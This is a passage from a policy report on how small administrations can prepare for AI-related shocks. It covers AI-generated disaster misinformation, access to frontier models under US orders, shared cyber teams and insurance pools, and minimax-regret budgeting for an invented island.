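No study gives the right interval between practice sessions for a town office. The Manchester responders had practised about two months before the attack, and one doubted whether the response would have gone as well after six months. Three months is a reasonable starting interval for payroll. Staff should record how long each session takes and how many errors they make, and practise more often if results get worse or less often if they stay good. Real work, such as the one housing claim in ten, is better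 practice than a special drill because it includes the awkward cases.

### False videos, voices and notices

During an emergency, people look for information faster than officials can publish it. As Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, AI-generated videos spread on social media, including one of sharks in a flooded hotel pool and another of Kingston's airport in ruins. *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media* (Chan and Sobhan, 2025) reports that these and other fakes drew millions of views. Many of their makers probably wanted clicks and advertising money, but the clips could still do harm because they appeared among genuine footage and could crowd out safety warnings.

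As Hurricane Melissa neared Jamaica, the government put forward a known spokesperson, information minister Dana Morris Dixon. She said many of the videos in her WhatsApp groups were fake and urged people to follow official channels. She and other ministers held a joint briefing to give "correct information", according to The Standard's *AI generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica*.

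After the storm, a notice about hurricane grants circulated. The responsible ministry explained that it was a real message from 2024 about an earlier hurricane, and named the official sources to follow (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025). Software that detects AI content would not have caught it. The national cyber incident team also warned of fake donation websites and directed donors to the single official one (Jamaica's Office of the Prime Minister, *Jamaica Cyber Incident Response Team Issues Urgent Warning*). None of these accounts measures how many people saw the corrections or acted on the fakes, so they show a sensible response but not how well it worked.

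A town should teach residents where to check whether a message is real, since the visible flaws in AI videos are disappearing. It can choose one web page, one local radio station and one recorded telephone line, print their details on every tax bill, and use them for ordinary news such as road closures so that residents know them before an emergency. The radio and telephone matter most if attackers take over the website. Residents should also be able to recognize the town's spokesperson and a deputy before anything goes wrong.

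The town could aim to correct a dangerous falsehood within 30 minutes. The correction should begin with the true information, then identify the false message without reposting it, and give the time of the next update. In the payroll exercise, it might read, "Your bank details are safe and you do not need to confirm them. A text asking you to do so is false. We will update this page at 3 p.m." If officials do not yet know whether a report is true, they should say so and give a time for the answer. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) reports that rumours are spreading too fast for emergency managers to keep up and are slowing disaster relief. Staff should therefore write a few messages and get them approved in advance, leaving blanks for the details.

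Staff can be deceived too. A caller with the mayor's cloned voice might order the technician to shut down the water pumps, or the finance head to release a payment. Staff could check such orders the way a charity checks changed bank details, by calling back on the number in the paper list. The mayor should promise in writing never to punish anyone for doing so.

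## Sharing staff, access and risk with others

A town can write and rehearse its own incident plan, but it can't keep security specialists on duty all night, test a frontier model or absorb the cost of losing its largest employer. Small administrations can do these things only by sharing staff, access and risk. In 2026 governments learned how little control they have over access to the strongest models.

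### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected defenders access so they could repair important software before criminals had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 further organisations. The company set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

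Within weeks the White House blocked a plan to extend access to about 120 organisations, citing national security and limited computing power, according to the research group ORF Middle East. In early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan and much of western Europe. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* does not list Singapore among those countries.

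Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Few organisations in a small state could meet that standard. The state still benefits if its software suppliers are partners, but Anthropic did not name the new partners, so the invented island should ask its payroll supplier whether anyone has checked the supplier's code with a model of this class.

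*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model with safeguards against misuse, and gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, according to GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the reason for the order. The company believed the government had learned of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and said that other public models could find the same minor flaws.

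Some early partners, including the security firm Dragos, kept access to the older preview. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) lists the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among those cut off. But Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* shows that shortly before the order, the agency had been offered access but did not have it, so it probably lost the offer rather than existing access.

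On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than 100 US companies and institutions return to Mythos 5 (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the controls four days later, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols and report malicious activity. He can reimpose them (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July, so a town that had built a service on it would have needed, with no warning, a fallback for 19 days.

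Access widened again in August, when Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside its code-scanning product. It was also working with security companies to build the model into their products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that users of such products receive a suggested repair or an alert but cannot direct the model. This may be the most useful form of access for a small administration, because it probably has nobody who could direct the model.

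Since October, organisations, including government teams and nonprofits, have been able to apply for more direct access at one of three levels, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The lowest level covers incident response and checking for flaws, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. From 15 December, applicants will need a login method that resists phishing, such as a physical key. For the highest level, Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Prices have also fallen to about a third of what the preview cost in April, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

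### What Singapore told its parliament

Singapore, a rich small state with close ties to the main AI companies, had no access either. Its digital ministry told parliament on 5 May that the government could not use Mythos and knew of no local bank that could (MDDI, 2026). The ministry added that it did not count on getting each new frontier model early.

Without access to Mythos, Singapore relied on published tests, threat reports and partners who did have the model. It also developed its own security tools to avoid depending on one outside party. The ministry saw Mythos as one step in a steady progression, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable hacking capabilities and was easier to get. It advised organisations, among other things, to know which systems they have and to install fixes faster, both of which a town can do without a frontier model.

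Kenneth Tiong, an opposition member of parliament, thought the government's economic planning took access to frontier AI for granted. He proposed trading the country's expertise in data centres for guaranteed access, according to The Online Citizen's *Kenneth Tiong warns ESR omits critical frontier AI access risk facing Singapore* (2026). After the June order, he asked how Singapore would protect itself against further US restrictions. MDDI (2026) replied in writing in July that only a small share of uses, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, need frontier models. It expected export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access, and planned to use several providers. When another member asked about AI cyberattacks in August, MDDI (2026) referred her to the May answer.

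The ministry's view seems right for most services, because a benefits office can work well with last year's model. It is less reassuring for cybersecurity, where a delay of a few months matters. By December 2026 a government security team could apply directly to Anthropic for access, which was impossible in May. But its access would still depend on a foreign company's rules and on the US government, which had already shut the model down once.

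### Aligning with a superpower or coordinating with others

*In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, describes two options for middle powers. They can align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for technology, or they can coordinate with similar countries and negotiate as a group. Small states face the same choice with less to offer.

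The best argument for aligning with the United States or China is that the next leap in AI will probably come from one of them, so a close partner may get it sooner. A partner can also get technology it could not build alone. The United Arab Emirates, for example, got nationwide access to a chatbot through an OpenAI programme. Aligning with China can be cheap. DeepSeek's V4 models cost about a seventh as much as a comparable American model, and US government testers put them about eight months behind the frontier, according to ORF Middle East.

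However, a partner has no guarantee of access in a crisis. The June order applied even to citizens of close US allies. Aligning with China also carries risks. In April Beijing ordered the US company Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from Beijing to Singapore. ORF Middle East also expects US agencies to scrutinise companies that rely heavily on Chinese models, much as they did with Huawei's network equipment. Alignment works best for a country that has something its partner needs, such as spare electricity, and keeps a second provider it could switch to within weeks.

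Coordination can give countries bargaining power that none of them has alone. The strongest example is the EU's campaign for access to Mythos. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the European Commission in May. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would secure access, if needed, once its powers to enforce the AI Act began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, five months after Anthropic announced the first version, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

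The pressure may not have caused this. Anthropic had agreed in principle in June, and OpenAI gave ENISA its GPT-6 Astra model within about a week of release. The EU has hundreds of millions of customers and a law that lets it examine models, while a group of islands has neither. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* proposes that poorer countries pool early warnings and compare weaknesses in banking, energy and public administration. That would take less bargaining power than getting access to models, but someone would have to run it.

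Coordination is slow, and meetings take staff time. To succeed, the group needs specialists who can use whatever access it wins and one negotiator who can speak for all its members. Even the EU's AI Office began enforcement with only 36 people.

A small state does not have to commit fully to either option. The island can rent American models, keep a Chinese open-weight one in reserve and join its neighbours' response team. It should be more careful about a deal that gives one partner control of its data centres or public records, because such a deal would be very hard to reverse.

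### Four things small administrations share

Small administrations already share staff and buying power in several ways, although not always for AI.

| Form | Working example | Cost | Speed | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional cyber response team | ASEAN Regional CERT | $10.1 million over ten years | About five years from first talks to a channel for warnings | Joint drills |
| Shared adviser | Singapore's security officers for small firms | State has paid up to 70% of the fee | Quick, since consultants already exist | Little evidence on attacks prevented |
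| Joint purchasing | Eastern Caribbean medicines service | Surcharge on orders, reduced over time to about 9% | About three years to cover its own costs | Prices 44% lower in one survey |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including the EU | No joint budget; over $11 million in research pledges at launch | Six months from agreement to first meeting | Joint tests of models |

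ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, had discussed a regional cyber emergency response team since 2020 and opened its offices in Singapore in October 2024, according to The Star's *Asean emergency response team aims to counter regional threats* (2024). Singapore is paying the full cost, which CSA Singapore's *Singapore and ASEAN Member States Deepen Commitment to Enhance Collective Cybersecurity* puts at $10.1 million over ten years. Split among the ten countries that were then members, that would be about $100,000 a year each, less than many governments pay for two specialists. The team's channel for exchanging warnings started in May 2025, and members first used it in a drill described in CSA Singapore's *CERTs from ASEAN Member States Gather in Singapore for the First Time*.

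Shared warnings help most when several organizations use the same supplier. In July 2024 an attack on one technology company disrupted payments at nearly 300 small financial institutions in India, according to FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos*. The first institution to notice could have warned the rest, though a warning would not have restored the supplier's service.

A shared adviser suits places that need advice regularly but not every day. Singapore's scheme lets small firms hire a part-time security chief. The International Monetary Fund has shared advisers among governments since 1993 through a centre in Fiji, which helps 16 Pacific countries with taxes, budgets and statistics. Governments could share an adviser on AI in the same way. If one cost $90,000 a year including travel, six islands would pay $15,000 each and get about 38 working days each. The adviser could read contracts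 and set up trials on past claims. The islands should not count on the adviser in an emergency, because an attack on a shared supplier would leave all six needing help at once.

Joint purchasing requires members to promise to buy together. The Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States has bought medicines for nine small countries and territories since 1986. Suppliers offer lower prices because they win or lose all nine customers at once. In a 2001–02 survey of 20 common medicines, the organisation found that its prices were 44% below what individual countries paid. The GovAI Coalition's members, by contrast, share questions for suppliers but buy separately.

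AI systems are harder to buy together than medicines, because each island still has to test a product on the island's own claims. The islands can negotiate together over the price, monthly copies of their data and the right to run those tests. They should also sign with two suppliers, so that one bankruptcy doesn't stop the service on every island.

Governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 and have since renamed it to emphasise measurement and evaluation. Singapore, the only small state among the founders, led a joint exercise that tested models in ten languages, including Malay and Swahili, which few countries would have done alone. Chatham House notes that the network was not designed for political action, and would like it to share information about threats and support rapid response teams. For now, the network offers small states test methods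 but no emergency help.

### Insurance that pays on a measurement

Caribbean governments share the cost of disasters as well as staff. In 2004 Hurricane Ivan did damage worth about twice Grenada's yearly output, and governments in the region asked the World Bank to help them design a common insurance fund. The Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility, now CCRIF SPC, opened in 2007, and donors provided much of its starting capital. Its members include 19 Caribbean governments and several in Central America.

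Each government pays a yearly premium based on its risk and on how much cover it wants. After a hurricane, CCRIF feeds the storm's recorded path and wind speeds into a computer model that estimates the government's loss, without anyone inspecting the damage. For example, if a government bears the first $10 million itself and insures half of the losses above that, and the model estimates a loss of $30 million, CCRIF pays half of the remaining $20 million, or $10 million. The money arrives within 14 days, and the government decides how to spend it.

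| Event | Payout | Estimated damage | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, earthquake, 2010 | $7.75 million | $7.8 billion | 0.1% |
| Dominica, Hurricane Maria, 2017 | $19.3 million | $1.3 billion | 1.5% |
| Grenada, Hurricane Beryl, 2024 | About $44 million | About $218 million | 20% |
| Jamaica, Hurricane Melissa, 2025 | $91.9 million | $8.8 billion | 1% |

Most of these payouts covered a small part of the damage. They paid for the first weeks, when a government has to clear roads and pay staff while its tax revenue collapses. Haiti's payout was about 20 times its premium that year.

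A payout tied to a measurement can also fail to match the damage. In 2024 Jamaica received nothing from a separate $150 million bond, which depended on air pressure, because the pressure during Hurricane Beryl did not fall low enough in the specified places. The same bond paid in full after Hurricane Melissa.

### Why AI shocks are harder to insure

A similar fund for AI shocks would need a measurement that no member can influence. Members can't change the wind speeds that weather agencies record, but the government that would receive the money also supplies the count of lost call-centre jobs, and employers might time layoffs to fit the rules. If the policy covered only losses caused by AI, the fund would also have to prove that AI caused them.

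Outages are easier to measure. Some private insurers already sell policies that pay for each hour a cloud service is down. Suppose the island bought cover of $50,000 a day, starting on the fourth day of an outage. If it had depended on Fable 5 in June, the policy would have paid for 16 days of the 19-day outage, or $800,000. The contract would have to state that it covers outages caused by government orders, because insurers often exclude acts of state. Since 2023, for example, Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude large state-backed attacks.

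The premium is hard to set. Records of Atlantic hurricanes go back to 1851, so an insurer can estimate how often a storm of a given strength will hit Grenada. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, and each new model could make an old record misleading.

All the members may also have losses at the same time. Suppose six islands each have a 5% chance a year of needing $5.4 million for laid-off workers. The fund would pay out an average of $1.62 million a year, so each island would owe $270,000 a year before running costs. If the islands' bad years are unrelated, a reserve of $10.8 million, enough for two payouts, would be sufficient in about 99.8% of years. But if call centres on all six islands close because of one new AI model, the fund needs $32.4 million at once. The premium is the same, but the reserve must be three times as large, which is as much as the islands would need in total if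 each kept its own.

CCRIF reduces this problem by covering earthquakes and heavy rain as well as hurricanes, operating across a wide area, and buying its own insurance on the world market. An employment fund could reduce it by covering sudden mass layoffs from any cause and choosing members with different economies, such as one island with call centres, another with a cannery and a third that depends on tourism. A small group of islands that all rely on call centres would do better to save individually or arrange a joint credit line.

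### Why sharing breaks down

Sharing arrangements often depend on one generous member. Singapore pays for the ASEAN team and has run a cyber leadership programme for Southeast Asian and Pacific governments since December 2025, according to MFA Singapore. Poorer countries benefit, but they have little say over a budget they do not pay into, and a new government in Singapore could cut it. Even a small fee, based on each member's budget, gives everyone a reason to attend and a right to complain. Members with more staff may resent answering everyone else's emergencies, so the agreement should limit the days of help each member can request.

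A government may delay reporting a break-in for fear of frightening investors or embarrassing a minister, and its neighbours then lose days in which they could have fixed the same flaw. If every member waits, no one is warned. Members can agree to share the technical details of an attack, such as the flaw and the addresses the attackers used, without naming the victim. In a group of six small islands, people may guess the victim anyway, which is a good reason to send reports through a larger regional team.

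Donors often leave for reasons unrelated to the project. The US aid agency USAID pledged $3.8 million when the network of AI safety institutes launched, and the US government dismantled the agency the following year. A shared adviser would face the same risk. If a donor paid 80% of the $90,000, each of the six islands would pay $3,000, rising to $15,000 if the donor left. Members should set aside part of the difference from the first year and agree to give a year's notice before any of them leaves.

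The Eastern Caribbean medicines service also started with American aid. It added a surcharge to every order, and within about three years its members were paying for it themselves.

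## Choosing where to spend a small budget

Sharing staff makes some protection cheaper, but the invented island still has only $1 million a year for preparation. Offline backups, a system for paying laid-off workers or a national AI model could each use all of it. Many governments choose using a risk register. Officials multiply the chance of each event by the harm it would do, then spend on the events with the highest scores.

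Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a serious ransomware attack in the next three years at 30% and the harm at $30 million. She gives the call centres a 10% chance of closing, with harm of $20 million. Multiplying chance by harm gives $9 million and $2 million, so ransomware clearly comes first. A second adviser accepts the harm figures but puts both chances at 10%, which gives $3 million and $2 million, close to a tie. Neither ranking takes account of what the money can buy, so both would stay the same if backups doubled in price or if a single measure helped against both events.

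*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways that planning around a forecast goes wrong when the forecast is poor. People may argue about the forecast instead of the solutions, or they may trust it and choose a plan that fails when events turn out differently. Another RAND publication, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that advice based on predictions can undermine trust.

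### Starting from the plan

Robust Decision Making, a method from RAND, starts with a plan and looks for futures in which the plan fails. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. RAND followed the method's four steps with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California.

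In the first step, the people involved agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. The agency had a 2005 plan to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but the plan did not account for climate change. The agency decided to count the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate.

In the second step, a computer model runs the plan through many possible futures. RAND used 200, which differed in climate, the price of imported water, the spread of water-saving technology and how well the agency carried out its plan. The plan failed in about 120 of them.

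The third step is to find out what the failures have in common. Costs rose sharply only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, noticeably less of it reached the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The agency could therefore stop worrying about the other three uncertain factors.

Finally, people compare ways to fix the weakness and, if necessary, start again with a better plan. Keeping the agency's plan but checking the gap between supply and demand every five years, and acting whenever it passed a set limit, cut the failures from 120 to about 30. The agency chose to do this and also to recycle more water and store more surplus for dry years, which left 25 failures. A longer list of improvements would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

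RAND was testing its own method, and its results come from simulated futures, not real droughts. Even so, most of the improvement came from monitoring and an agreed rule for acting, much like the island's signposts and triggers.

The method can also show that a conclusion depends on one doubtful assumption. Before the US Congress renewed a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would not compensate uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors over thousands of model runs and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about compensation.

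The method usually looks for a plan that does well enough in many futures, a rule that philosophers call robust satisficing. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines reasons for this rule from decision theory and voting theory. If each future counts as one vote, the result depends on who draws up the list. With more dry futures among the 200, the water plan would have failed more often, even though the plan and the climate were the same. Counting futures therefore reintroduces some judgement about odds, and officials should disclose how they chose the list.

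### Four plans for $1 million

A small office can follow the same steps with a table instead of a computer model. The island's officials compare four plans, each costing $1 million, in four possible futures over the next three years: ransomware locks the government's systems, the call centres close, the foreign supplier of payroll and customs withdraws, or change comes slowly without a shock. The table gives the total loss to residents and the treasury in millions of dollars. All the figures are invented, and another island would need its own.

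| Plan | Ransomware | Call centres close | Supplier withdraws | Slow change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups only | 8 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Payment system only | 30 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| National AI model | 30 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Backups plus payments | 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

Regret is the difference between the loss under a choice and the loss under the best choice for the future that arrived. If L(p, f) is the loss under plan p in future f, then:

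R(p, f) = L(p, f) − the lowest L(q, f) of any plan q on the list

If ransomware strikes, the lowest possible loss is $8 million. An island that had split its money would lose $12 million, so its regret would be $4 million. The minimax-regret rule finds the largest regret of each plan and picks the plan for which that figure is smallest:

Choose the p with the smallest M(p), where M(p) = the highest R(p, f) in any future f

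| Plan | Ransomware | Call centres close | Supplier withdraws | Slow change | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups only | 0 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Payment system only | 22 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 22 |
| National AI model | 22 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Backups plus payments | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Backups plus payments wins because it comes within $4 million of the best plan in all four futures, although it is never the best plan itself. Each of the other plans is at least $11 million worse than the best plan in at least one future.

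### What would change the choice

Compared with the split, backups alone save $4 million if ransomware strikes and cost $8 million more if the call centres close. The two plans do equally well in the other futures. Backups alone therefore have the lower expected loss only if ransomware is more than twice as likely as closure. The first adviser, who puts ransomware at 30% and closure at 10%, should prefer backups alone, and the second should prefer the split. By the same arithmetic, the payment system alone beats the split only if closure is more than six times as likely as ransomware. As with the town's break-even point for its fallback, the cabinet doesn't need the true odds. It only needs to judge which side of these thresholds they fall on.

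If all three shocks are rare, slow change is almost certain, and the national AI model has the lowest expected loss because it saves $1 million in that future. It stops being the best choice once each shock has more than a 4% chance of happening over the three years, or a little more than 1% a year. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so it can lead to overspending on protection where good records show that a shock is very unlikely, but the island has no such records.

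The answer depends more on the two 12s in the bottom row, which assume that half the money buys backups that work and half buys a payment system that works. If nobody could restore the cheaper backups, the split might lose $30 million to ransomware. Its largest regret would then be $22 million, and backups alone would be the better choice. The split remains the better choice as long as its ransomware loss is below $19 million, so the island should restore a full system from a sample backup before it divides the money.

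Judging plans only by whether they are good enough can give a different answer. If the cabinet will accept a loss of up to $15 million, or 5% of the yearly budget, only the split passes in all four futures. With a limit of $10 million, the split fails in two futures and backups alone fail in only one. The ranking changes because this rule counts a $12 million loss the same as a $30 million loss.

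Adding a bad plan to the list can also change which of the other plans wins under minimax regret. Suppose a salesman offers to move every system to a foreign cloud company that promises to repay any ransomware loss. The island would lose nothing to ransomware but $30 million if that company withdrew. The rule rejects this fifth plan, but including it lowers the smallest possible ransomware loss to zero. The split's regret in the ransomware case rises from $4 million to $12 million, so backups alone win with a maximum regret of $11 million. Before calculating, officials should therefore remove any plan they would never adopt, and they should treat a result as close as $11 million against $12 million as a tie.

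The four futures also leave out two shocks happening at once. If ransomware and closure came together and the total loss were the sum of the two, the split would lose $24 million, backups alone $28 million, and the other two plans $39 million and $50 million.

### Rating abilities instead of losses

The island's method needs a dollar figure for every combination of plan and future, and governments often cannot produce these figures. In August 2026, a pilot by Mengesha and colleagues instead used simple ratings to work out which abilities a national government needs in an AI crisis.

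The pilot covered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power through AI, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each kind, the team chose three yes-or-no features and looked for scenarios that matched every combination. A cyberattack, for instance, could be intentional or not, use a capability held by few people or many, and run with or without human approval. This method makes it harder for one type of threat to dominate the scenarios. Terrorism featured in 12 of 15 official US planning scenarios from the 2000s, which skewed the list of abilities drawn from them.

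The team then paired actions with targets, such as cutting off an AI system already in use, to make a list of 65 abilities. Raters first answer three yes-or-no questions, which the pilot calls gates:

- Does the scenario create a need for this ability?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

They also score the ability from 1 to 3 on both effectiveness and harm to others. The pilot's "no-regret" count is the number of scenarios in which the ability is needed, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for harm. Unlike the regret in the island's table, this count doesn't compare the ability with the best alternative. The pilot's "minimax" rule is also different, and favours abilities that have no substitute.

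Mobilising institutions and taking joint international action ranked high under most of the rules, so a government could start on both before deciding how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities strong enough to change the course of a crisis, since good coordination seems to help almost everywhere but rarely end a crisis by itself. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for cutting off deployed AI systems.

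These rankings are weak evidence. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. They say they treat the ranking as tentative. They also gave every scenario equal weight, so the choice of scenarios affects the result, as it does in Robust Decision Making. They assumed a generally competent government, so the ratings are a poor fit for a ministry with two IT staff. The pilot also left out mass layoffs and supplier failures, and it gives no guidance on when to invest.

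Its most useful advice, which costs almost nothing to follow, is that a government should name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check its contacts with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators. Mengesha and colleagues cite Chatham House's finding that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, rather than beforehand.

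The newer *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, introduced in the OECD article *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (4 December 2026), starts from the same problem. Three researchers developed it with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. It advises policymakers to reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm spreads and keep the ability to adapt, rather than rely only on estimates of likelihood and harm. The island could take unneeded systems off the internet, stop using one supplier for both payroll and customs, and sign two-year contracts instead of seven-year ones. The guide is too new for anyone to know whether governments that follow it suffer less, but checking a budget against its three aims is a quick way to notice that all the money is going to one of them.

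### General capacity or AI-specific spending

Some researchers would spend most of the money on making government work better in general. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a paper about AI and jobs, recommends measures that help whichever forecast proves right, including technical skills in government, early-warning systems and stronger protection for workers. Gandhi and colleagues treat state capacity as relevant to every AI risk they cover, and suggest measuring it by tax revenue and the impartiality of public services. The UK's influenza plan shows the risk of preparing too narrowly. The island's winning plan is also general, since backups help after a fire and a payment system helps after a hurricane.

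The case for AI-specific spending is that a well-run office can still fail in new ways. Honest and efficient clerks may approve a benefits system that wrongly rejects people with irregular earnings if nobody knows how to test it. General capacity also takes years to build, and a ministry can describe almost any new post as "resilience". In the pilot, the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 36% for cyberattacks and 62% for loss of control, so existing institutions seem to cover familiar threats better than unfamiliar ones.

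*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that governments track what AI can do, apply stricter controls to riskier uses and revise their rules regularly, without committing to a single forecast up to 2030. It warns against both waiting for certainty and rushing under pressure from suppliers or politicians.

A shock needs an AI-specific response only if its cause changes what officials must do. A payroll fallback is the same whatever stopped the wages, but an AI system that decides claims needs its own tests, and staff need some practice with cloned voices. These extras cost little for a small administration. The part-time officer who follows AI developments costs the island $3,000 a year, and a trial on past claims takes a few days of clerks' time. The rest of the budget can go to general measures.

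### Preparing or relying on larger states

A small state could also leave the worst dangers to larger states, which have the computing power, the specialists who test models and legal authority over the companies that make them. Mengesha and colleagues note that it is easier to cut off computing power in the country where the computers are. They also found that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated abilities at once, so a small state that paid for only two or three might waste its money.

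*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), an earlier paper by Mengesha, gives another reason to look beyond the individual state, arguing that no single actor can contain system-wide harms such as cyber risks or cascades of disinformation. It also finds few proposals for coordination and crisis management, so a small state may be relying on arrangements that larger states have not yet made.

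Help from abroad can also arrive late or stop suddenly. The United States gave Costa Rica $25 million the year after its ransomware crisis, when the tax and customs systems were already running again. The American order that shut down Fable 5 also cut off users in allied countries. If one new AI model cut call-centre jobs in many places at once, larger governments would look after their own workers first. No foreign government has a list of the island's 1,500 call-centre agents or the authority to pay them.

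The island should therefore rely on larger states to test frontier models and, if necessary, shut them down, because it could do neither alone. It should pay for its own first month of any shock, including backups, wages and emergency income. Relying on others also takes some preparation, because the island needs a named contact, with a deputy and a telephone number, to answer when a foreign regulator calls at night.

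### A national AI model or bought services

The argument for a national AI model became stronger in June 2026. No foreign supplier or government could withdraw a model that ran on the island's own computers. Residents' data would stay on the island, local engineers would gain experience, and the model could work in a language that large companies neglect.

The figures in the island's table are still a reason not to spend the whole budget on a national model. Compared with splitting the budget, the national model saves $4 million if the supplier withdraws and $1 million under slow change, but it costs $18 million more if ransomware strikes and $8 million more if the call centres close. If those last two shocks each have a 10% chance, the national model has the lower expected loss only if the supplier has more than a 60% chance of withdrawing.

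Even this is generous to the model, because it assumes the model would work and could take over most of what the supplier does. As with the town's benefits software, it would probably replace only part of the product. IVADO's *Governing with AI* (2026), from a Canadian AI research consortium, reports that more than 80% of AI projects fail. The figure covers AI projects in general, so it is only a rough guide to a national model. If the island's model failed at the same rate, the average loss after a supplier withdrew would be $5.2 million, only slightly less than the $6 million under the other plans. The model would then have the lowest expected loss only if each of the three shocks had less than about a 0.8% chance of happening over three years.

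Bought services fail too, and the same 80% figure is a reason for a town to be cautious about any AI purchase. But ending a two-year contract for a disappointing product is easier than stopping a project after buying servers and hiring engineers.

As a middle option, a government can keep an open-weight model as a backup for a few tasks, and several islands could share the server and the technician. A richer state with engineers and cheap electricity might reasonably build more, as might a country whose language existing models handle badly. The country with the poorly served language would be paying mainly for a better service, so it should compare the cost with spending on schools and clinics rather than with the cost of a backup.

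### What a town, a union and an NGO should buy first

A town preparing only for cyberattacks should start by taking unneeded systems off the internet, because that is the cheapest defence. An offline backup with a tested restore is the better first step against several kinds of shock, since it also helps when a supplier goes bankrupt, an update destroys records or a server room floods. Together, the two cost the town with 200 staff between €5,000 and €13,500 in the first year, so it can probably afford both. Its backups should start with the data behind whichever service scored worst in its exposure check.

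A union should first pay for an elected member's time to monitor technology, which costs about $700 a year at the island's wages. The member's findings are useful in bargaining, whether jobs disappear through layoffs or a hiring freeze. A consultant's report would cost more and soon be out of date. The union should also keep an offline copy of its membership list, which costs little more than the drive.

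An NGO that holds sensitive files would regret a leak most, because nobody can make the information secret again. The refugee charity with 12 staff should first buy two physical security keys for each person, for up to €1,200 in total, and require them for email and the client database. An encrypted drive for the offline copy costs far less. After that, the charity can start saving for its three-month reserve.
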